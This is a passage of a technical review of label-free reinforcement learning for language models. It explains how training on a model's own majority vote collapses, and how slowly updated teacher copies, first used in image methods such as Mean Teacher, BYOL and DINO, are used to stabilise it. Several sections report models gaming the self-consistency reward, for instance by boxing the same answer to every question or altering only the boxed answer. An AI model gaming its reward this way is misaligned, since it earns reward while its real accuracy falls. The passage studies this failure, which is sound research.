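# Slowly updated teacher copies as a source of reward in label-free training

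## Training a language model on its own majority vote, and how it collapses

Label-free reinforcement learning methods train a language model on problems without using correct answers. The model produces several responses to each problem, a program computes a reward from those responses, and training makes the better-rewarded responses more likely. A common version rewards responses that end in the model's most frequent answer. With this version, accuracy often rises for several hundred training steps and then collapses. One safeguard is to take the most frequent answer from a second copy of the model, whose weights lag behind those of the first. Researchers call the model in training the student (or the policy) and the lagging copy the teacher.

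### Rewards from an answer key

Label-free training modifies an older method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which needs an answer key. Most of the work uses mathematics problems because a program can easily compare two final answers. For each question, the student samples several responses, or rollouts, each containing written reasoning and a final answer. The student is prompted to put the final answer in a box so that a program can find it. The program checks only the boxed answer, not the reasoning, and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the key and 0 otherwise.

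Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, turns these rewards into a training signal by comparing the rollouts for one question with each other. Suppose the student samples G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of rollout i, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give it in *Co-rewarding*, is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

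Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

If 5 of 8 rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about 0.77 and each incorrect one about −1.29. The training step raises the probability of the tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time) in the correct rollouts and lowers it in the incorrect ones. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, whether it is part of the reasoning or the boxed answer. GRPO also limits how far one step can usefully move a token's probability, and subtracts a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the student's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model.

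When all eight rollouts get the same reward, whether they all fail or all succeed, every numerator is zero and the question contributes nothing to the GRPO update.

### Replacing the key with a vote

Answer keys cost money, and for problems that no human has solved they do not exist. In 2025 two groups replaced the key with a vote. Zuo and colleagues introduced test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which trains a model on the very questions it is about to face. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, introduced self-rewarded training (SRT), which they ran mainly on large training sets and tested on other problems. The reward is the same in both. The student samples N rollouts y₁ to y_N, a program finds their most frequent final answer, and

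r(y) = 1 if answer(y) is the most frequent of answer(y₁), …, answer(y_N), and 0 otherwise.

The winning answer is a pseudo-label, meaning that training treats it as correct although nobody has checked it. Earlier work had also trained models on majority answers, but typically for one round or a few. TTRL and SRT are online methods, which take a new vote among the current student's answers at every step. In most of their experiments, Shafayat and colleagues drew 16 questions per step and 32 rollouts per question, and used the same rollouts for voting and training, so the vote needed no extra sampling. They used RLOO instead of GRPO, though the voting method doesn't depend on that choice. RLOO subtracts from each reward the mean reward of the other rollouts and, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation.

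A model can learn from its own majority vote if the vote is right more often than the average rollout, a condition Shafayat and colleagues describe as a positive generation–verification gap. For example, a student might get a question right in 40% of its rollouts, with the other 60% scattered over many different mistakes, none of them above 10%. A single rollout is more likely wrong than right, but a vote among 32 will almost always pick the correct answer. The vote then gives the same rewards as an answer key, and training can raise the 40%. The vote adds no new knowledge, so if the most common answer to a question is a mistake, the same procedure makes that mistake more common.

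The method works well at first. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and measured its average accuracy on three sets of competition problems. With the MATH and AIME training sets, SRT roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy, essentially matching the peak that the same algorithm reached when trained on true answers. With DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 questions, SRT reached about 75% of the final accuracy achieved with true answers. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, also did as well early in training as it did with true answers.

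### Collapse

In majority voting, the model supplies both the answers and the standard for marking them, whereas an answer key is independent of the model. The model can therefore earn more reward by being right more consistently or just by being more consistent. A model that answers "1" to every question always agrees with itself and earns full reward. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an optimal policy under the SRT reward, and that we should expect training to find it whenever it is easier to learn than real skill.

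In their DAPO run, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. After 1,200 steps the student boxed "1" for all prompts. He et al. also saw accuracy fall as the vote reward rose, and they found that the entropy of the student's outputs (a measure of how spread out its probabilities are) dropped faster than under training with true answers. They also tuned the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts. Some settings helped a good deal, but even with the most stable combination the student collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

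In such training, the reward looks best when the model is performing worst, but a few true labels are enough to expose the problem. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO with its answers, and stopping training when accuracy on that sample peaked also kept accuracy near its best on the other test sets. However, this method reintroduces a small answer key, and it ends training at the peak without making further progress possible.

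*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives why one answer spreads across unrelated questions. It treats the final answer as a choice among categories, where the score of each answer k contains a term b_k that is the same for every question. The gradient step changes b_k in proportion to the summed advantages of the rollouts that ended in k. Rollouts with the majority answer have positive advantages whether or not that answer is correct, so winning the vote on one question raises b_k. Because all questions share b_k, answer k then becomes more probable on every question and more likely to win the next vote on a different one, which raises b_k again.

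The end state is hard to leave. Once every rollout in every group gives the same answer, all advantages are zero, and only the KL penalty can still move the student. Zhang and colleagues and Ye and colleagues use coefficients of 0.001 to 0.005 for that penalty, so its effect is probably weak. The derivation is simplified, since it holds the scores of all other answers fixed and treats an answer of several tokens as one unit, but it fits what Ye and colleagues observed. As accuracy fell, the number of different final answers per batch of questions shrank rapidly, until all the questions in a batch received the same answer, and later different batches shared that answer too.

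### What collapse damages

Zhang and colleagues give an example from a student that had collapsed under majority-vote training. The question asks for m + n, where m/n is 3 + 1/(3 + 1/(3 + 1/3)) in lowest terms. The student correctly simplified the expression to 109/33 and added 109 and 33 to get 142, but in its next sentence it gave m + n as a boxed "0".

They also tested Qwen3-4B-Base on seven benchmarks before and after collapse. Besides majority voting, they tried two rewards that involve no vote, one for high self-certainty and one for low entropy. Both reward the student for confidence in the tokens themselves. All the training questions were mathematical, as are the first four benchmarks in the table. LiveCodeBench tests programming, CRUX tests the understanding of short programs, and MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

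| Benchmark (accuracy in %, before → after collapse) | Majority vote | Self-certainty | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.4 → 2.8 | 68.4 → 2.8 | 76.6 → 2.8 |
| GSM8K | 64.06 → 4.85 | 44.81 → 3.34 | 82.79 → 2.35 |
| AMC | 40.81 → 1.36 | 35.39 → 2.71 | 43.37 → 3.46 |
| AIME24 | 9.17 → 0.00 | 8.85 → 0.00 | 12.81 → 0.00 |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.16 → 24.36 | 25.88 → 14.22 | 26.35 → 18.60 |
| CRUX | 53.00 → 52.75 | 50.12 → 8.12 | 50.75 → 31.75 |
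| MMLU-Pro | 51.06 → 50.19 | 48.84 → 29.71 | 50.22 → 28.13 |

All three students' scores collapsed in mathematics. The majority-vote student lost almost nothing elsewhere. Its CRUX score fell by a quarter of a point to 52.75, which a model that could no longer reason would not reach. The students in the other two columns suffered broader damage and repeated the same phrases until they ran out of space, on code as well as mathematics. Zhang and colleagues suggest that majority voting may corrupt only what the student writes in the box. The code and multiple-choice tests are not scored on the boxed answer, so they don't detect the fault.

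Ye and colleagues provide stronger evidence for this reading because they intervened on training. They first measured the KL divergence separately for answer tokens and reasoning tokens. Under majority voting, it rose sharply on the answer tokens and much more slowly on the reasoning tokens. They then masked the gradient on the tokens inside the box, so the vote still set the reward but training could change only the reasoning and the formatting around the answer. Accuracy stayed stable over ten passes through the data. Their method has other components, but removing only the mask brought the collapse back. With a quarter of the normal gradient on the answer tokens, training remained stable; with half, it slowly degraded, and with three quarters, it collapsed quickly.

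Changing the answer in the box is also the easiest way to game the reward. The reward depends only on that answer, while the KL penalty adds up over every token that departs from the reference model, so changing a few tokens in the box adds much less penalty than rewriting hundreds of tokens of reasoning.

The reasoning in the "142" example was intact, but this is not true of all collapsed students. When the SRT student boxed "1" after 1,200 steps, the surrounding text was an incoherent mix of stray words and symbols, with no working. Shafayat and colleagues used a different model and algorithm for that run, so it is hard to say whether it had collapsed further in the same way or had collapsed in a different way.

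### Wrong labels, drifting labels and lost variety

Discussions of collapse tend to run together three problems that need different remedies.

Wrong pseudo-labels are the most obvious danger, but they do not by themselves cause collapse. He and colleagues picked 32 DAPO questions on which the starting model's majority vote among 64 rollouts was wrong and the winning answer held more than 40% of the rollouts. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on those questions with the usual vote reward. In a few early steps one or two votes matched the true answers, and after step 100 none did. The student did not collapse, and its accuracy rose on two competition sets outside the training data. This does not show that wrong labels are harmless on 17,000 questions, because the size of the training set matters a great deal. In a companion experiment of 600 steps, students trained on 32 or 128 questions stayed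 stable, and students trained on 512 or more did not. He and colleagues think that a small set leads the student to memorise a few answers without changing its general behaviour. The result does show that collapse involves something besides wrong labels, and a variant of SRT with labels from a fixed checkpoint, which also stayed stable, supports this conclusion.

A fixed checkpoint prevents the labels from drifting. Under an online vote, the label for a question can change from one pass to the next, although the true answer stays the same. Zhang and colleagues tracked label accuracy during majority-vote training and found that it rose briefly, then sank to near zero, so many of the wrong labels at the end had replaced correct ones. The early rise was also drift. As the student improves, its votes improve, and labels frozen at the start would miss that gain. This creates a dilemma for any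 remedy, because updating the labels from the student's votes can introduce both its improvements and the constant answer.

Loss of variety can do harm well before accuracy collapses. Ye and colleagues ran majority-vote training directly on test questions, as TTRL does, and measured average accuracy over eight rollouts and pass@8, the share of questions that at least one of the eight gets right. On the AMC competition set, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average accuracy rose from 17.47% to 21.08%, while its pass@8 fell from 49.40% to 31.33%. Average accuracy also rose for the two Qwen models they trained, while pass@8 fell from 56.63% to 49.40% and from 63.86% to 55.42%. The students had become more reliable on some questions but had stopped finding the answer to others. The training is meant to narrow the range of answers somewhat, and a student that answers a question correctly in all eight rollouts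 has lost nothing of value. The harm comes from losing rare correct answers, because an answer that no longer appears in any rollout can't win a later vote.

A slowly updated copy of the student mainly helps against drift. Suppose the student has begun to box "0" in the fraction problem, while the copy still votes for 142. If the copy's vote is the label, rollouts that end in "0" get no reward, and GRPO pushes the student back towards 142 as long as some of its rollouts still end in that answer. The copy cannot correct a mistake it shares with the student, and it has to keep changing for the labels to improve. Co-rewarding-II, one of Zhang and colleagues' methods, and the related M-GRPO both take their labels from a slowly updated copy.

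## The origin of averaged teachers in image recognition: Mean Teacher, BYOL and DINO

Researchers in image recognition were training networks against slowly updated copies of themselves by 2017, eight years before Co-rewarding-II applied the idea to a language model's majority vote. Mean Teacher (2017) used the copy to get more out of a small number of true labels. BYOL (2020) and DINO (2021) use no labels at all, so a network that gives the same output for every picture satisfies their training objective perfectly, just as a student that answers "1" to every question satisfies a majority vote. Neither method collapses to this constant output in its standard form. The BYOL and DINO papers also report runs with one part removed or changed, which show how much of the stability comes from the copy's slow updates.

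### Mean Teacher

Semi-supervised learning combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. One way to use the unlabelled images is to assume that a slight change to an image should not change the prediction. The network processes the same image twice with different random noise, such as a shift of two pixels, and training penalises any difference between the two predictions, which requires no label. In the Π model, which Laine and Aila had proposed shortly before, a single network produces both predictions and so acts as its own teacher.

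Tarvainen and Valpola (2017) warn in *Mean teachers are better role models* that the targets a network generates for itself may be wrong. If those targets outweigh the true labels, the network keeps confirming its mistakes and stops learning anything new. They call this confirmation bias and try to reduce it by building a better teacher from the student, without additional training.

Laine and Aila had already tried one kind of averaging, in which each image has its own running average of past predictions. That average changes only once per epoch (one pass through the data), so whatever the student learns reaches the targets slowly, and more slowly still with a larger data set. Mean Teacher averages the weights instead, after every training step:

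teacherₜ = α · teacherₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) · studentₜ

The student's gradient comes from two costs. A classification cost compares its predictions with the true labels, where there are any. A consistency cost applies to every image x, and is the expected squared distance between the class probabilities of the two networks:

J = E ‖f(x, teacher, η′) − f(x, student, η)‖²

Here η and η′ are separate draws of noise. The teacher counts as a constant, so the gradient changes only the student.

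Tarvainen and Valpola tested the method on SVHN, a set of 73,257 photographs of house-number digits, and kept the labels of only 250. A network trained on those labels alone had an error rate of 27.77%. The Π model reduced this to 9.69% and Mean Teacher to 4.35%. With all the labels, both had an error rate of 2.50%, so the averaged teacher helped only when labels were scarce.

The gain comes from better targets. Averaging weights over many steps cancels some of the random movement of individual steps, and after an initial period the averaged network was more accurate than the student. Its targets then improved the student, which improved the average. When the researchers computed an average but did not use it as the teacher, the student learned more slowly and began to overfit earlier.

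The best decay depended on the stage of training. Tarvainen and Valpola used 0.99 for the first 40,000 steps, because the student improves quickly early on and old weights should soon lose their influence on the teacher. They used 0.999 afterwards, when averaging over more steps helps. Good values spanned roughly an order of magnitude, and accuracy fell quickly outside that range.

Even 250 labels are enough to prevent collapse here, because a student that gave every image the same prediction would have a high classification loss despite a consistency loss of zero.

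### BYOL

In *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (2020), Grill, Strub and colleagues trained a network without labels. They wanted it to learn a representation of each image, which is a list of numbers describing the image that is useful for later tasks. To measure the representation's quality, they froze the trained network and used labels to fit a linear classifier to its output. They used ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, so random guessing gives 0.1% accuracy.

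For each image, BYOL makes two views by random cropping, flipping, blurring and colour distortion. The student turns one view into a vector z, and the teacher turns the other into a vector z′. The student also has an extra component, a small network q called the predictor, which tries to predict z′ from z. With both vectors scaled to length 1, the loss is their squared distance:

L = ‖q(z) − z′‖²

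The method adds the same loss with the views swapped. The gradient updates the student and the predictor, and the teacher's weights are an exponential moving average of the student's.

An experiment with an untrained teacher motivated this design. A network with random weights reached 1.4% accuracy, but when Grill and colleagues kept it fixed as the teacher and trained a student to predict its outputs, the student reached 18.8%. This suggested that making the improved student the next teacher should help again, and a moving average of the student's weights does this continuously. Grill and colleagues took the idea of a lagging copy from deep reinforcement learning, where most methods keep the copy fixed for a time and then replace it. They chose the average because it changes more smoothly.

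They then varied the teacher's decay, training for 300 epochs each time:

| BYOL's teacher | Decay α | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed random network | 1 | 18.8 |
| Moving average | 0.999 | 69.8 |
| Moving average | 0.99 | 72.5 |
| Moving average | 0.9 | 68.4 |
| Current student, no lag | 0 | 0.3 |

For the three moving averages, the table gives the starting decay, which rises to 1 by the end of the run. Varying the update rate 1 − α a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 0.001, changes accuracy by only about four points. Training is stable but the result is poor if the teacher never changes, and training fails if the teacher has no lag. The table gives 0.3% for the teacher with no lag, but the paper's appendix gives that figure for a version in which the gradient also flows into the target, and 5.5% for a current copy that receives no gradient. Both are far below the best result of 72.5%.

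Other experiments in the same paper show that the lag is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary to prevent collapse. With the averaged teacher in place but the predictor removed, accuracy was 0.2%. Grill and colleagues note that this variant amounts to Mean Teacher without its labels. When they copied the student into the teacher at every step but multiplied the predictor's learning rate by ten, accuracy was still about 66.5%.

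Grill and colleagues base their explanation on the predictor. The best possible predictor outputs the average teacher output z′ for a given student output z, so the remaining loss is the variation in z′ that z cannot account for. Discarding information about the image cannot reduce this loss and will usually increase it, so a constant z is a bad choice as long as the teacher's outputs still vary. This argument requires a near-optimal predictor. Grill and colleagues suggest that the slow average mainly serves to keep the predictor near-optimal, because a predictor can keep up with a teacher that changes slowly.

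Averaging also helps somewhat when collapse is not a risk. SimCLR, a contrastive method, pushes the representations of different images apart, which prevents a constant output. Adding an averaged teacher to the version of SimCLR used in these experiments raised accuracy from 69.4% to 70.7%. Using an up-to-date copy of the network as the teacher, with the gradient stopped, gave 69.2%, so the gain came from the averaging.

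### DINO

Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, did without the predictor. In their method, DINO, student and teacher have exactly the same architecture, and each outputs a probability distribution over 65,536 categories that have no assigned meaning. The student receives both large and small crops of an image, and the teacher only the large ones. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two distributions,

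L = −Σₖ P_teacher(k) · log P_student(k),

so the student has to infer from a detail what the teacher outputs for most of the picture. The teacher is again a moving average, with a decay that rises from 0.996 to 1.

DINO centers and sharpens the teacher's scores before converting them to probabilities. Centering subtracts from each category's score its running mean over recent images, so a category that scores highly for every image loses its advantage. Sharpening divides the scores by a small number, the temperature, which concentrates the probability on the top categories. The two steps have opposite side effects, and training collapsed when Caron and colleagues removed either one, even with the averaged teacher still in place. With centering alone, the teacher spread its probability evenly over all categories, whatever the image, while with sharpening alone it put all its probability on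 one category.

They also compared four ways of building the teacher from the student. They trained for 300 epochs and measured accuracy with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image according to the most similar labelled images. Accuracy was 0.1% when the teacher was a copy of the current student or of the student from the previous step, 66.6% when it was the student from the previous epoch, and 72.8% when it was a moving average of the student. A lag of one step therefore does not prevent collapse, but a lag of one epoch (about 1,250 steps at their batch size) does, even without averaging. BYOL also reached 66.6% on the same architecture.

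DINO's need for a lagging teacher depends on what else constrains the output. Caron and colleagues tried two stronger alternatives to centering, a softmax across the batch and the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm. Both push the images in a batch to spread across the categories. The accuracies below come from a linear classifier.

| Operation on the teacher's output | Averaged teacher (%) | Current copy (%) |
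|---|---|---|
| Centering | 76.1 | 0.1 |
| Softmax across the batch | 75.8 | 72.2 |
| Sinkhorn–Knopp | 76.0 | 71.8 |

DINO works without any lag when it uses either of the stronger operations, though averaging still adds about four points. It needs the lag when it uses centering alone. A slow teacher can therefore compensate for a weak balancing rule, but the collapse without centering suggests that the teacher cannot replace balancing entirely.

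The running mean used for centering has its own decay, and it must also change quickly enough to follow the teacher. Accuracy after 100 epochs was 69.4% with a decay of 0.99, but only 0.1% with a decay of 0.999, because the mean changed too slowly and the model collapsed.

As in Mean Teacher, the averaged teacher was more accurate than the student, and in DINO this held throughout training. Caron and colleagues did not see this with the previous-epoch teacher, which is just a copy of the student from one epoch earlier. This probably explains much of the six-point difference between the two, since both lag the student enough to avoid collapse but only the averaged teacher supplies better targets than the student's own outputs.

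### Stability without a slow teacher

Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, removed the slow teacher from BYOL and kept the rest. In their method, SimSiam, the target comes from the current student, and a stop-gradient operation makes training treat that target as a constant. SimSiam reached 67.7% accuracy on ImageNet after 100 epochs, but removing either the stop-gradient or the predictor reduced this to 0.1%. Chen and He conclude that a moving average may improve accuracy but is not what prevents collapse. Their comparison with BYOL supports the claim about accuracy, but only with longer training. SimSiam led their reproduction of BYOL by 68.1% to 66.5% after 100 epochs, while BYOL led by 74.3% to 71.3% after 800.

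BYOL fails without a lagging teacher while SimSiam succeeds without one, probably because their predictors learn at different speeds. *The Common Stability Mechanism behind most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches* (2024) observes that SimSiam depends on a fast-learning predictor, whereas BYOL's learns more slowly, and infers that averaging must compensate for the slower predictor. Consistent with this, BYOL without lag recovers to about 66.5% when its predictor learns faster.

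Chen and He also tried computing the targets in advance and keeping them fixed for 10 steps, 100 steps or a whole epoch. All three versions worked, and those with 10 and 100 steps did slightly better than SimSiam itself. Another variant replaced the predictor with a running average of the output for each image, with a weight of 0.8 on the old value. It reached 55.0%, while the same method without the average failed completely. So averaging an image's outputs over different views can sometimes take the predictor's place, but BYOL's average of weights did not prevent collapse on its own.

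Chen and He say they can't explain why SimSiam avoids collapse. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* (Tian, Chen and Ganguli, 2021) offers an explanation for a much simpler case, in which student, teacher and predictor are each a single matrix. It shows that when the teacher is a current copy of the student, removing either the stop-gradient or the predictor shrinks the student's weights to zero, so every image has the same representation.

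With both parts present, and after some further simplifications, the representation splits into separate directions that grow or shrink independently. One simplification is that the teacher's weights are always τ times the student's. Let p be the strength of the predictor along one direction, σ² the variance that the random distortions add, and η the weight decay, a steady pull of all weights towards zero. Then

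dp/dt = p² · [τ − (1 + σ²)p] − ηp

When p is small, the growth term is proportional to p² and the decay term to p, so decay wins and the direction dies out. Above a certain threshold, growth wins and p settles at a stable positive value. The threshold (with the minus sign) and the stable value (with the plus sign) are

p = [τ ± √(τ² − 4η(1 + σ²))] / (2(1 + σ²))

For example, let η = 0.04 and σ² = 0.5. If the teacher has caught up with the student (τ = 1), the threshold is 0.043 and the stable value is 0.62. If the teacher's weights are half as large as the student's (τ = 0.5), the threshold rises to 0.13 and the stable value drops to 0.2. Below a τ of about 0.49, there is no positive solution and the direction collapses from any starting point.

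The teacher's lag is represented by τ, which is small early in training, when the student's weights grow quickly and the teacher's trail behind. The student's target is therefore small at first and grows as the teacher catches up, which Tian and colleagues call an automatic curriculum. The lag helps by slowing the student's growth enough for the predictor to stay aligned with the student's representation. But in this model, a very slow teacher also slows learning, and a small τ raises the threshold, which can keep more directions from escaping collapse.

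In their experiments on STL-10, a smaller image set, the benefit of averaging depended heavily on the predictor. With a linear predictor constrained to be symmetric, BYOL reached 75.09% with averaging and 36.62% without. With an unconstrained linear predictor, it reached 74.51% and 72.85%, so nearly all of the benefit disappeared. The theory covers linear networks with very regular data, so its exact thresholds will not apply elsewhere, but it predicts which of these combinations fail.

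### The Dual Student objection

An averaged teacher's weights are an average of past students' weights. In *Dual Student*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue that this limits what the teacher can teach. If the student settles at some set of weights, each update multiplies the teacher's distance from those weights by α, and the distance goes to zero. The teacher's predictions then match the student's own. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Ke and colleagues found that the distance between a student and its averaged teacher approached zero during training, while two independently trained networks stayed well apart.

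Confirmation bias is again the practical concern. If the student is consistently wrong about an image, the error accumulates in the average, and the teacher's targets then reinforce it. In a two-class illustration, a student trained with Mean Teacher never corrected one misclassified example, while a student paired with an independent network corrected it quickly.

Dual Student replaces the teacher with a second student that starts from different weights. Each student learns from the other only on examples where the other's prediction is confident and does not change under noise, because simply training the two to agree makes them pass on their errors and collapse into each other. With 1,000 labels on CIFAR-10, the method reduced the error rate of a standard 13-layer network from 16.84% to 12.39%. Some of this large gain may come from the filter for reliable predictions, which is also new,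 rather than from the second student's independence.

The objection is compatible with the finding that averaged teachers are often more accurate than their students. Averaging cancels errors that change from one step to the next, but an error that the student repeats at every step enters the teacher once it has lasted long enough. Ke and colleagues also had true labels to correct the student, which label-free training lacks.

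*Run Away From your Teacher* (2020) observes that once BYOL's student and teacher converge, the loss should reduce to simple agreement and cause collapse, yet this does not happen in practice. This does not refute the objection, because the predictor and the stop-gradient can account for BYOL's stability at that point. SimSiam uses both, has no lag from the start, and does not collapse either.

### What carries over to language models

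The teacher in Co-rewarding-II follows the same averaging rule, receives no gradient, and faces the same trade-off between staying frozen and following the student too closely. The best decay values do not transfer as easily, because a decay of 0.999 has a quite different effect in a short run than in a long one. BYOL's 300 epochs at a batch size of 4,096 are about 94,000 updates, whereas the majority-vote students of He and colleagues and of Shafayat and colleagues collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps.

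The targets also differ, because BYOL and DINO compare whole vectors or distributions, while a majority vote produces one discrete answer. A small change in the teacher makes a small change in the BYOL or DINO target. The voted answer stays the same as the teacher's answer probabilities shift gradually, then switches all at once when another answer becomes the most common. The image methods also give the two networks different views of a picture, so agreement requires them to find something the views share. The rollouts in a vote all respond to the same question and differ only through random sampling.

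The most important difference is in the safeguards against collapse. Majority voting has no predictor or centering, but it has an extreme form of sharpening. Caron and colleagues note that as the temperature goes to zero, DINO's target puts all its probability on the top category, and a vote does much the same to a set of sampled answers. The closest image counterpart to majority voting with an averaged teacher is therefore DINO without centering, which collapsed onto a single category for every image. An older image method, UIC, took hard labels of this kind from the previous epoch and relied on balanced sampling to avoid collapse.

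Ye and colleagues derived a mechanism for language models in which an answer that wins votes gains a score bonus on all questions. DINO's centering would address this mechanism because it subtracts such a shared bonus. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) gives a similar account of SimSiam, in which the predictor and stop-gradient together push outputs away from their common mean. A version of centering for voting might discount an answer according to how often it wins across unrelated questions, but this would need some care because small whole numbers really are common answers to mathematics problems.

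This evidence suggests that lag alone would not prevent collapse in a language model. But the image networks started from random weights, whereas a language model starts from extensive pretraining. BYOL's frozen teacher was untrained, and its student reached only 18.8% accuracy. The majority vote of a frozen language model is already correct on many questions, and SRT stayed stable without a predictor or centering when its labels came from a fixed checkpoint.

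## How a slow copy's answers become the student's reward

Co-rewarding-II and M-GRPO both use an averaged teacher. Co-rewarding-II chooses the pseudo-label by a vote among the teacher's answers alone, while M-GRPO also counts the student's answers, which outnumber the teacher's three to one. The two methods can therefore reward different answers to the same question, even with the same teacher and student.

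### One training step of Co-rewarding-II

Ordinary GRPO already keeps a second model in memory, the reference model for the KL penalty, which is normally a frozen copy of the student from the start of training. Zhang and colleagues turn this copy into the teacher by updating its weights and having it answer the training questions. Each training step takes a batch of 128 questions. For each question:

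1. The student samples eight rollouts, y₁ to y₈.
2. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's.
3. The teacher samples eight rollouts of its own, ỹ₁ to ỹ₈.
4. A program finds the most frequent final answer among the teacher's rollouts, which becomes the pseudo-label.
5. Each student rollout earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it does not.
6. GRPO converts the eight rewards into advantages and updates the student.

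In symbols, the vote is

label = the answer a with the largest count Σⱼ 1[answer(ỹⱼ) = a]

where 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The advantages follow the usual GRPO formula. The teacher follows the same averaging rule as in Mean Teacher, with a decay α that rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 over a run. The paper's pseudo-code places both weight updates inside the loop over questions, but its formulas number them by training step, so one update per batch is the natural reading.

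The student update itself is standard GRPO. For every token it maximises

min(c · Aᵢ, clip(c, 0.8, 1.2) · Aᵢ) − β · KL

where Aᵢ is the rollout's advantage and c is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the student sampled it. The clip function holds c between 0.8 and 1.2, so pushing a token further than that in the rewarded direction gains nothing. The coefficient β is 0.001.

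The reward carries only one final answer per question from teacher to student. The teacher may write thousands of tokens of reasoning to reach its eight votes, but the student never trains on that text. Zhang and colleagues call the method a kind of self-distillation, though distillation usually means training one model to reproduce another's outputs, which gives the student much more information than a single voted answer.

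In ordinary majority voting, each student rollout helps determine the label used to reward it, but in Co-rewarding-II it has no influence on that label. What the student learns can change later labels only through the teacher's weights, which take in 1% of the student's weights at each step early in the run and a smaller share later.

The teacher begins as a copy of the student, so in the first step Co-rewarding-II differs from majority voting only in drawing a fresh set of rollouts for the vote. The labels become more independent of the student as the teacher's and student's weights diverge.

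### When teacher and student disagree

Suppose five of the teacher's eight answers are "12" and three are "15", while three of the student's eight answers are "12" and five are "15". The label is the teacher's majority answer, "12", so three student rollouts get a reward of 1 and five get 0. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484. Each "12" rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = 1.29, and each "15" rollout has an advantage of (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77.

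If the student had voted on its own answers, the label would have been "15" and every sign would have changed:

| Source of the label | Label | Advantage of each "12" rollout | Advantage of each "15" rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's vote (5 to 3) | 12 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Student's own vote (3 to 5) | 15 | −1.29 | +0.77 |

From the same eight rollouts, one rule makes "12" more likely and the other makes "15" more likely.

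This calculation is the same whichever answer is correct. If "12" is right and the student has begun to drift, the teacher's label corrects it. But if "15" is right and the student has just learned to solve the problem, the teacher's label penalizes the correct answer until enough of the student's new weights have reached the teacher. This second problem is called staleness, and it comes with any lag between the student and the teacher.

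The teacher's label also has no effect unless at least one of the student's rollouts matches it. If a share p of the rollouts match, each matching rollout has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each of the others has −√(p/(1 − p)). When only one rollout in eight matches, it gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, so a rare matching answer is strongly reinforced. A student that gives the teacher's answer 10% of the time will produce it at least once in 57% of groups of eight rollouts, but at 1% this falls to about 8%. The teacher's vote can therefore limit a student's drift, but it can do little to correct a student that has already stopped giving the right answer.

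### Noise in an eight-vote label

A vote among eight rollouts is a small sample. If the teacher's true probabilities in the example were 62.5% for "12" and 37.5% for "15", a new set of eight rollouts would choose "15" about one time in four, assuming the program breaks ties at random. With 32 rollouts from the same model, this would happen about 8% of the time. On average the student would still move towards "12", but many steps would push it towards "15".

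Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*, measured this kind of noise in four other label-free methods, including plain majority voting. They fixed one correct and one incorrect response to a question, then resampled the other 15 responses in the group 100 times. With an answer key, the correct response never had a negative advantage and the incorrect one never had a positive one. Without a key, the same response's advantage was often positive in some groups and negative in others.

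Co-rewarding-II moves the noise from the student's sample to the teacher's but does not remove it. Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B-Base five times with Co-rewarding with a teacher and five times with majority voting, changing only the random seed for sampling. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.76 points for Co-rewarding and 0.69 for majority voting. That difference is too small to rank the methods on five runs, but the results don't suggest that a slow teacher makes accuracy depend less on the seed. When Wang and colleagues averaged each response's advantage over many possible groups instead of using only one, the standard deviation for Co-rewarding fell to 0.55 points.

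### M-GRPO pools the votes

Bai, Wu and colleagues (2025) also use a running average of the student as the teacher in *M-GRPO*. They call this teacher the momentum model, after momentum contrast, an earlier method for images, and give 0.99 as an example of its decay. For each question, the student and teacher both sample rollouts, and all their answers go into a single vote. The teacher supplies a quarter of the rollouts, which is 8 of the 32 in the default setting.

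M-GRPO is otherwise similar to Co-rewarding-II. It uses the teacher's rollouts only as votes and computes the mean and standard deviation in the advantage from the student's rollouts alone. M-GRPO updates the teacher at the end of a step, whereas Co-rewarding-II updates it in the middle of the next step, before the teacher answers. The different order has no practical effect, because in both cases the teacher's weights already include a share of the current student's weights when it votes.

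Pooling makes a large difference when the two models disagree. Let the student cast s₁ votes for its favourite answer and s₂ for the teacher's favourite, and let the teacher cast t₁ and t₂ votes for the same two answers. The teacher's favourite wins if s₂ + t₂ is greater than s₁ + t₁, or equivalently if

s₁ − s₂ < t₂ − t₁

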